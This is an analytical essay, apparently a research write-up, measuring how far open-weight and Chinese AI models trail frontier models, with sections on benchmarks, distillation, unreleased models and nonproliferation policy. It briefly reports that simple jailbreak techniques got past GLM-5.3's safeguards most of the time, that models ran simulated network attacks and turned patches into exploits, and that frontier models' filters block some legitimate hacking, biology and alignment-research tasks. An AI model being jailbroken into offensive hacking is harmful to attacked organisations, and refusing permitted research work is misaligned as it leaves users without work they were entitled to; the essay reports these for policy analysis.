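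The next major follower, Kimi K3, was still below the jump. In a joint assessment in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave it 32% on ExploitBench, 44 points below the 76.2% that The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports for the leading American models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests general command-line work, Mozilla reports 88.3 for Kimi K3 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap of half a point. The contrast may partly reflect who did the testing, since government testers ran ExploitBench, while the company behind a model ran most of the tests in Mozilla's comparison. Even so, the two gaps differ far too much for one number to describe both.

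### Why one index showed the gap closing

Trends in the lag depend on the weights too. Dborin found that the lag of open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. A straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Using another Artificial Analysis scale, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind on that date.

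Dborin didn't take the forecast seriously, and repeated the calculation for 18 of Artificial Analysis's individual benchmarks. The average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. The lag in coding had dropped from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other benchmarks had grown moderately. Open-weight models were catching up in coding, but the combined index made it look as if they were catching up in general.

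Mozilla's estimate can be extrapolated in the same way. In its fit, the length of task that models can handle doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a closed-model doubling, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But METR's tasks are mostly in software, where Dborin found the lag shrinking fastest, so we shouldn't expect the same in other kinds of work.

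### Long tasks and paid work

Most benchmarks consist of short tasks that are easy to mark. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives this as one reason why AI's scores have risen faster than its economic effects. If followers do worse on long or messy work, a scale built from short tasks will make them look closer to the frontier than they are.

In UK AISI's hacking tests, two follower models were further behind on long tasks than on short ones. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on short tasks. On The Last Ones, it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a frontier model in hacking even at release. UK AISI considers the long tasks weaker evidence because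 it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stops partway lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan.

The gap also depends on how a long task is scored. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the leading American models completed 28.5, or 1.7 times as many. The gap is wider when only completed attacks count. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

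Several benchmarks are designed to test AI models on work that people pay for. OpenAI's GDPval draws its tasks from occupations in the industries that contribute most to US economic output. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, and an AI agent succeeds if judges find its work at least as good as the professional's. Both are closer to real jobs than mathematics competitions are, but GDPval covers office work that a model can do from files, and freelance projects are a small and unusual part of the labour market.

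On GDPval-AA v2, Artificial Analysis's own version of the first test, GLM-5.2 scored 1,524, level with GPT-5.5, which was about two months older. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 rating points, which Mozilla calls the largest rating gap among the benchmarks the two models shared. If the ratings work like chess ratings, judges would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time.

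These ratings warrant caution. Mozilla says experts grade the test, but Artificial Analysis says the judges are a panel of AI models. Human performance is set at 1,000, so by the chess rating formula, GLM-5.2's rating implies that the judges would prefer its work to a human's about 95% of the time.

People who graded AI work against their own standards were much less impressed. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own operations, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, with roughly the information a new employee would get. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with clearly defined tasks, on which the closed frontier models did best. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round with newer models, none of which met the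 standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Eleven tasks from one employer are too few to calculate a lag, but they suggest that a follower can be close to the frontier on benchmarks and much less useful at work.

SemiAnalysis thinks weighting by economic output is a mistake, because it expects the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can use the best models very profitably (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). Its *GDPx* benchmark therefore has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

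Followers are a long way behind on GDPx. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. The best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%, so every Chinese model on the leaderboard got less than three-fifths of Astra's score. The gap is partly by design, because SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects the best models to be worth most. The benchmark's weights are also a forecast of spending, which differs from how customers spend their money today.

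The evidence that followers trail further on long and paid work is therefore suggestive but mixed. The hacking simulation, Epoch AI's office tasks and GDPx support this. GDPval-AA v2 and Mozilla's task-length estimate don't, though AI judges marked GDPval-AA v2, and Mozilla's estimate mostly covers software.

### Choosing weights for a purpose

A buyer should weight tasks by its own workload. By CAISI's scores, GPT-5.5 would be only 3 points better than DeepSeek V4 Pro for a tutoring company whose work is 70% mathematics and 30% science, but 17.5 points better for a company whose work is 80% software and 20% science. Both companies could reasonably ignore hacking and abstract reasoning, which together make up two-fifths of the equal-weight average.

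Buyers should also count refusals as failures, because a refused task leaves the work undone. The safety filters on Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes block tasks in hacking, biology and alignment research, which lowers their GDPx scores. SemiAnalysis publishes a second leaderboard that leaves out these three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. Kan and colleagues say either leaderboard could be called the correct one. For a customer in biology, the first leaderboard is more useful because it includes biology and counts refusals against the models.

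A statistical agency needs weights for the whole market. Ideally it would weight models by what customers spend on them, and weight the tasks in its quality measure by what customers use the models for. It would also have to update both sets of weights, since usage changes quickly. GDP shares are a poor substitute because an industry can be a large part of the economy and buy very little AI. Until someone publishes spending data, an agency could calculate its index under several sets of weights and report the range. Zhu's 56-model check suggests the range could be wide.

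A government worried about one dangerous capability should measure that capability alone rather than average across fields. In CAISI's May results, weighting fields equally gives an overall lead of 20 points, which understates the 39-point lead in hacking. When the gap is measured in months, an average can instead overstate it. GLM-5.2 lagged by six months overall but only four in hacking, so the overall figure would have overstated the time before it matched a given frontier model's hacking ability. Testers measuring a dangerous capability should also switch off the model's outer safeguards, as CAISI did.

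Even an average within one field may be too broad. ExploitBench gives credit for several levels of success. Kimi K3 scored 32% without reaching the highest level on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20. If only the highest level is dangerous, the relevant comparison is 20 to zero, and Kimi K3's overall score can't be used to calculate the lag at that level, because no follower had yet reached it.

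## How long a lead lasts and what ends it

The leader in AI can stay ahead for years even if each new capability is exclusive to the frontier for only a few months, because by the time followers match one capability, the leader has others.

According to Epoch AI, every model that topped the Epoch Capabilities Index from 2023 to about the end of 2025 came from the United States. An American model was still first in December 2026, yet Chinese models trailed by only seven months on average.

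Individual companies hold the lead much more briefly. The top score on the index rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 in late 2026, and the record passed from one laboratory to another 12 times, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data. The 13 spells in the lead over those roughly 44 months lasted a little over three months each on average. SemiAnalysis found that OpenAI and Anthropic now release a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days up to 2024. A customer who will accept any closed model therefore waits much less time for a rival version of a new capability than one who needs downloadable weights.

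### From 2023 to the end of 2026

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models took 5 to 22 months to match closed ones, depending on the benchmark. Later estimates are mostly shorter, but the trend depends on the index. This table gives the lag in months of some leading open-weight models at release. The figures come from yaroslavvb, Raschka and scaling01, and from strict look-backs on Epoch AI's tables.

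| Open-weight model | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | – | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 9.8 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | – | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | – | – | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2.2 | – | 8.5 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 | – | – |
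| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | – | 2.1 | – |

The lag seems to shrink on the Intelligence Index, go up and down on the Progress Index, and grow on Epoch AI's index. These trends differ partly because different models appear in each column. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 were unusually strong releases, so their two short lags make the later ones on Epoch AI's index look worse than they are. The choice of date also matters, since the Intelligence Index figure for Kimi K3 uses the date the model was announced, while Raschka used the date its weights were released.

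The long lag of DeepSeek-V3 is also less certain than it looks. yaroslavvb scored every model on a 2026 version of the index, whose tests are hard enough for 2026 models. Older models score near the bottom of it, where their order is noisy. The peak of nearly ten months may therefore be partly noise, in which case the steep fall after it is partly noise too.

The indices also differ in what they test. scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short coding problems, where followers have gained most, make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models passing American ones in late 2027 on that index, but never on Epoch AI's. Scores on the Intelligence Index can't exceed 100, which might have artificially slowed the leaders' measured progress, but when scaling01 corrected for this, Moonshot and Z.ai were still improving faster than the American companies.

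SemiAnalysis makes the strongest case that the lag is shrinking. It divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. That time roughly halved with each era, from nearly 17 months for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 8.5 months for o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5, which SemiAnalysis treats as the start of the era of agents.

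But three waits are a very small sample, and the length of the last depends on choosing Opus 4.5 as the model to pass. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of it and scored higher on SemiAnalysis's tests, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. With that figure, the waits are 17, 8.5 and 6 months, and the decline is slowing. The waits also measure only how long a level of capability stayed exclusive. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, the frontier had already moved well beyond both.

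The lag probably shrank between 2023 and early 2025 and has since stayed at roughly three to six months. The frontier's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index more than doubled after September 2024, so followers had to speed up by a similar amount just to stay the same number of months behind.

### The lag that was due to reach zero

In June, Dborin extended a straight line through the lag on the Intelligence Index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted this forecast because the average lag across 18 benchmarks was flat, at just under five months.

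On 3 December, Raschka put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the frontier on the Progress Index, where it scored 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, which came out two days before the forecast date, was 175 days behind at release. The scales differ, but 93 days is closer to Dborin's flat average than to zero.

The straight-line forecast was not robust even for the index it came from. A line from yaroslavvb's peak in December 2024 to GLM-5.2 in June 2026 reaches zero lag in late March 2027, almost four months later than Dborin's date. scaling01's curves for Chinese and American models cross even later.

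There is also reason to expect the decline to level off. A developer that only copies the frontier needs time to see what the leader has done, work out how, and train a model. Epoch AI suggests three months for the training run alone. Followers can get the lag well below that only by making many of the same advances independently, and they can take the lead only by making them first. Moonshot may already be making some advances independently. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days, so unless a short round of extra training was enough, Moonshot was probably working on much of the improvement before Fable 5.1 came out.

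Forecasts can also be too pessimistic about followers. In July, scaling01 projected from a trend line that Chinese models would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to June 2027. By 4 November, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and scaling01 rates Fable 5 within about a point of Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's scale. If the two Claude models are similarly close on the Progress Index, a Chinese model reached Mythos Preview's level seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, compared with the eleven months scaling01 had expected.

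### Cheaper training helps both sides

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to label photographs in a standard collection with 93% accuracy, and by 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of what such savings do to leaders and followers. (*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from its first developer to others.)

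In the model, a developer invests i dollars in computing power for training, or *compute*. Better chips turn each dollar into more computing operations, and better algorithms turn each operation into more performance. Combining the two gives

p = f(i)

where p is the performance of the trained model. The function f rises over time, so the same investment buys a better model each year. This has two consequences:

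- The *access effect*: the investment needed for a given performance falls, so more developers can reach it.
- The *performance effect*: the performance available for a given investment rises, so the developers who spend most can go further than anyone has before.

The access effect lets followers reach each capability that only the leader had. The leader still stays ahead through the performance effect, because it spends the most and benefits from the same savings as everyone else.

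We can roughly estimate how long a lead lasts by assuming that performance depends only on efficiency multiplied by investment. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches the leader's old level once the product of its own efficiency and budget has grown tenfold. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power available per dollar doubled about every two years, and that the computation needed for image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends increase efficiency about 3.6-fold a year.

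| Assumptions | Time to match a leader with ten times the compute |
|---|---|
| Efficiency grows 3.6-fold a year and the follower's budget stays the same | 22 months |
| The follower's budget also grows fourfold a year | 10 months |
| Copying and distillation also cut the compute needed to a third | 5 months |

The tenfold gap is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's estimate for training DeepSeek-R1 is also a tenth of its very rough guess for o1. The other numbers are more speculative, and efficiency may improve faster for language models than for image recognition. According to the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, the training cost of an existing capability may fall 60-fold a year. At that rate, the follower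 with a fixed budget would need only seven months to catch up. However, as commenters on the post noted, reasoning models move part of the cost from training to use, so training costs alone no longer show how expensive a capability is.

In all three rows of the table, the leader is still ahead when the follower arrives, as long as the leader keeps spending ten times as much. If the leader raises its spending faster than the follower does, its lead grows. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and is growing about fourfold a year.

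A developer with a general lead can still lose its advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling, while keeping it on others. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that extra spending could improve them very little while cheaper competitors kept improving. But Pilz and colleagues note that even a tiny lead may be worth a lot in contests such as securities trading or lawsuits, where the prize goes to whoever is better.

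### Published methods and people who change jobs

Better algorithms help followers only if followers learn about them. OpenAI published the design, data and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that efficiency improvements were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies.

Secrecy has slowed copying less than one might expect. Working from limited public information, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several other laboratories built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because a breakthrough shows rivals that a goal is possible, so they put their effort into reaching it.

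Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, and followers would have little need for their own experiments if they could simply adopt the leaders' methods.

Knowledge also flows towards the leaders. Frontier companies can read DeepSeek's published research as easily as anyone. Some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but others go the opposite way. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay.

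Once a developer has caught up, its policy on releasing model weights determines how far the capability spreads. If it publishes the weights, everyone with suitable hardware gets the capability on the same day, including people who could never have afforded to train the model. Developers often change these policies. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open source was the right path for AI, but Meta later moved towards closed models. Baidu went from closed to open after the success of DeepSeek-R1.

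### How much distillation explains

*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the useful answers, and trains its own model to answer similarly. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from Alibaba. Reuters found this case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) is based on that review.

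Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 7 billion parameters, the small model scored 92.8% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, close to R1's 97.3%, but 49.1% on the science benchmark GPQA, where R1 scored 71.5%. Distillation also can't replace the trial-and-error training that reasoning models need. From patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of several across a broad range of skills, but doubts that the factor is as high as ten.

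In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Just Security recounts. On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), in which they accused those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. They say the companies hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

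Some of the dates in the advisory limit what distillation can explain. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it could only have contributed to later versions. They also say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so the data can only have affected the last stage of training, although that stage may matter a lot for coding and other practical skills.

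China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, says that some American firms have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatens countermeasures. Chan's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry credited China's progress to its own technological strength. The three agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate but object to its scale and to the breach of the American companies' terms.

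A US official told Reuters that the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Settling this would require training the same model with and without outputs from American models, which only the developers can do.

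Epoch AI's estimate suggests an answer between the two. In the calculation above, a threefold saving from copying and distillation halves the wait from ten months to five, but budgets and general efficiency still close most of a tenfold gap. The estimate also fits a warning reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation. If distillation does halve the lag, followers would fall further behind without it, but they would keep improving.

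### From the data centre to the home computer

The best open-weight models are too large for ordinary computers, so a capability that anyone can download may still be out of reach for most people. Epoch AI's August 2025 study covered models that fit on one high-end gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and could run models with up to about 40 billion parameters. On four measures, including GPQA Diamond and the Artificial Analysis index, the best of these models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier.

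Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be longer than benchmarks suggest. The performance of R1's distilled versions is consistent with this, since the small models kept most of R1's ability in mathematics but lost much of its ability in science.

More recent evidence is limited. Tunguz, an investor, reports that Gemma 4 E4B, a free Google model that runs on a phone, matches GPT-4o, which was then 23 months old. The comparison uses HumanEval, an old test of short programming problems, so it is weak evidence about GPT-4o's other abilities. The largest open-weight models have become even harder to run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 70 times Epoch AI's limit for a gaming card. Its release gave companies with servers an open model that matched some closed ones, but home users still had to wait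 for a much smaller model to catch up.

### Models that the public never sees

Because companies have their models for some time before releasing them, the real lead between two laboratories is

real lead = public lag + time the leader kept its model private − time the follower kept its model private

The private period between finishing a model and releasing it can be longer than the public lag. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, as SemiAnalysis assumes, about 114 days passed before the public got Claude Fable 5. Suppose Anthropic also held Fable 5.1 for 114 days and Moonshot held Kimi K3.1 Pro for 30. The real lead would then be 148 days, although the public lag at release was 64.

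The leader probably waits longer to release a model in most cases. scaling01 thinks that American companies' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the gap, and suspected in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty over hacking and weapons-related abilities. SemiAnalysis replies that long delays are nothing new, so they can't explain why open models seem to be catching up faster than before. That is a fair point about the trend, but the delays still cause the lead to be understated throughout.

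By the end of 2026, the part of the lead hidden in unreleased models had apparently grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only or to stop training new ones. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

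These sources are anonymous, and nobody has published scores that would let us convert their accounts into a lead in months. But public evidence shows some of what the unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results.

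If the leading companies stopped releasing their best models, the usual measurements would become badly misleading. The public frontier would stay at Claude Fable 5.2, and if recent trends continued, an open-weight model would match it within months, bringing the published lag to zero. The real lead could meanwhile be growing, because followers can't distil a model they can't access, and because, as Epoch AI expects, frontier companies will increasingly use their best models to speed up their own research.

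## What the estimates imply for holding capabilities back

Governments have spent decades trying to keep the means of making nuclear weapons from spreading. A *nonproliferation strategy* for AI would apply the same idea to dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a power grid or helping a novice make a virus. The argument for it needs four premises:

1. Developers or governments can identify a dangerous capability in time.
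2. Only a few actors have it at first.
3. Policy can delay everyone else at an acceptable cost.
4. Defenders use the delay well.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for holding capabilities back. It argues that rival states can deter one another but terrorists are too unpredictable to deter, so governments must limit the AI capabilities terrorists can get. It proposes tracking advanced AI chips as closely as enriched uranium, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into the models that companies offer to the public.

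They don't expect to keep these capabilities from China. They consider it implausible to protect weights against the most capable spy agencies, and say that trying would drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. A public release worries them more than theft by a rival superpower, because nobody can undo it. The lag that matters for this strategy is therefore mostly the one between closed and open-weight models, rather than the one between Chinese and American models. A Chinese company could match the frontier without undermining the strategy, as long as it kept its weights private.

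### The premises against the evidence

Dangerous capabilities are easiest to identify in hacking. The highest level on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. In July 2026, the leading American models reached it on about half the tasks and Kimi K3 reached it on none, so a tester can see fairly clearly which models have this capability.

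Such a capability is harder to predict. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that Claude Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. A government relying on the trend would have expected that level of ability in about November 2026, but Anthropic announced the model in April.

Anthropic was also the only company with a model at that level for just a few weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and Digital Today reports that it solved 71.4% of UK AISI's hardest hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos. By July, four publicly available closed models had completed UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, according to UK AISI / CAISI.

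But not everyone who can pay for a closed model with working safeguards can use its hacking ability. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result fits what government testers found with other open-weight models. Few suppliers offered the capability without effective controls until GLM-5.3's weights came out.

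Whether policy can delay the rest depends on what it targets. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), distinguishes *frontier targets*, which concern the most advanced models at any given time, from *fixed-capability targets*, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. Training a frontier model takes more computing power every year, but matching a fixed capability takes less. Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin with a few enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

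If the computation needed for a dangerous model halved every nine months, the rate Pilz and colleagues reported for image recognition, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 2,500 after eighteen months and 625 after three years. A monitoring system that began with a few huge data centres would then have to cover many ordinary ones. Hendrycks and colleagues support chip tracking by citing a correlation of over 95% between a model's computing power and its performance, but that correlation doesn't show that the computation needed for a given level of performance stays the same.

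The evidence on whether defenders use the delay well is mixed. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Mantell and Stewart describe a spike in publicly disclosed vulnerabilities after the model appeared. But finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix, and the fix itself can help attackers. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at about $1,000 per release.

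### Delay or resilience

Toner accepts that AI could soon make terrorist attacks much easier, but thinks that trying to stop the spread of a fixed capability indefinitely would be ineffective and a threat to freedom. Toner would instead treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited time in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Preparation might include helping power and water companies rework their security against hacking, and screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment against biological attacks.

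There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability for a while. Toner supports modest measures of this kind, including the current practice of keeping the newest models closed. The other is to forecast the capability earlier, so that preparation starts before any model has it.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are more sceptical of restriction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they advocate resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks and warn that drastic controls could make things worse. According to a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their idea of resilience includes protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and legal capacity for defence, and choosing measures that help however AI develops.

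Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, addresses the nuclear comparison. Nuclear nonproliferation has needed an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that AI has one too, since only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. That is a good argument about training frontier models, but a much weaker one about running a model that someone has already published.

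*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting diffusion becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Suppose each follower is equally likely to take any time between 4 and 12 months to match a capability, independently of the others. A single follower would take 8 months on average, but the first of five would take 5.3 months and the first of ten 4.7. The public gets the capability when the first follower to match it publishes its weights, so policy has to delay every follower to gain any time.

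The most serious objection to relying on resilience is that defences may take longer to build than the buffer lasts. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Defences against biological threats are slower still, because vaccines and stockpiles can take years. Toner concedes much of this and is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years.

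The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution" and that it gives policymakers time to build resilience, although Toner reads them as wanting to prevent proliferation indefinitely. The camps still disagree about how much surveillance of chips and customers is justified to gain that time.

### How long the buffer lasts

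The length of the buffer is a sum:

B = h + L + c

Here h is the time the developer holds the model before announcing it, L is the lag until someone publishes open weights of equal capability, and c is the additional time until the capability runs on cheap hardware. An early forecast would add a fourth term at the start.

For h, we can use the six weeks between Anthropic's staff getting a model called Mythos Preview and the public announcement, or about 1.5 months. For c, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. That period starts at the frontier model's release, so it already contains the open-weight lag, which was about three months at the time. Subtracting it leaves 3 to 9 months. (Adding the full 6 to 12 months would count the lag twice.)

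| Lag to open weights (L) | Time until anyone can download it (h + L) | Time until it runs on a gaming card (h + L + c) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.5 months | 7.5 to 13.5 months |
| 6 to 7 months | 7.5 to 8.5 months | 10.5 to 17.5 months |
| 8 to 10 months | 9.5 to 11.5 months | 12.5 to 20.5 months |

Three months was Epoch AI's overall estimate in October 2025, and 6 to 7 months was its estimate for hacking a year later. The longest lag comes from the private benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?*

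For hacking, the middle column matters most, because an attacker can rent a server. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and about $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison. The delay before a capability runs on cheap hardware protects us mainly from people who can't risk letting a hosting company see what they are doing.

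GLM-5.3 is a real case to compare with the table. As of 17 August 2026, Z.ai had announced the model but was still holding back the weights, and by 17 September CAISI was describing it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. If it matched Mythos Preview, as Fasano and colleagues suggest, the lag was between 4.3 and 5.4 months, and the buffer from Anthropic's first internal use was about six months. GLM-5.3 is slightly below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's hacking scale, so the buffer for Mythos Preview's full capability may have been longer.

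Holding a model back delays followers only to the extent that they would copy it, distil it or take encouragement from seeing that it is possible. If followers learn nothing from a release, they arrive on the same date whether the leader publishes or not, and each extra month of h takes a month off L. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months, which would add almost six months to every figure in the table only if L stayed the same. Even when holding a model back doesn't delay followers, the leader can use the time to warn defenders.

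### Planning for the shortest lag

Suppose four dangerous capabilities take 3, 5, 7 and 9 months to spread. The average is six months, but a defence programme that takes six months will be late for two of the four. Planners should prepare for the shortest lag that the evidence makes plausible, because wasting some effort by being early is better than risking a successful attack by being late.

They should also measure the lag in the dangerous field itself, since GLM-5.2's lag was two months shorter in hacking than overall. They should keep the measurement up to date as well. UK AISI's range for hacking was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released during most of 2025 but later fell to 4 to 7 months, so a defender who planned around last year's figure would have had too little time.

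The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, concluded that officials can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in critical areas, particularly hacking. Its evidence is largely Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3, which supports a lag of about five months for one capability. That is close to six months, and a lag of either length isn't enough to establish that anyone was safe.

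A lag gives the earliest date on which people who depend on open models could attack. They also need a motive, a target and some organisation, so an attack may come much later or never. Others could attack sooner, for instance by stealing weights or tricking a closed model into helping.

Attackers may not need frontier capability either, because a follower model a year behind the frontier can still be good enough to breach a bank. The committee describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends judging Chinese systems by what they can do, not only by how far behind they are.

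### Chip export controls

Hendrycks and colleagues want sellers of advanced chips to obtain a licence for each buyer and report every resale. Inspectors would check that the chips were still where they should be. The chips could also report their own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres and shut down if they were in the wrong country.

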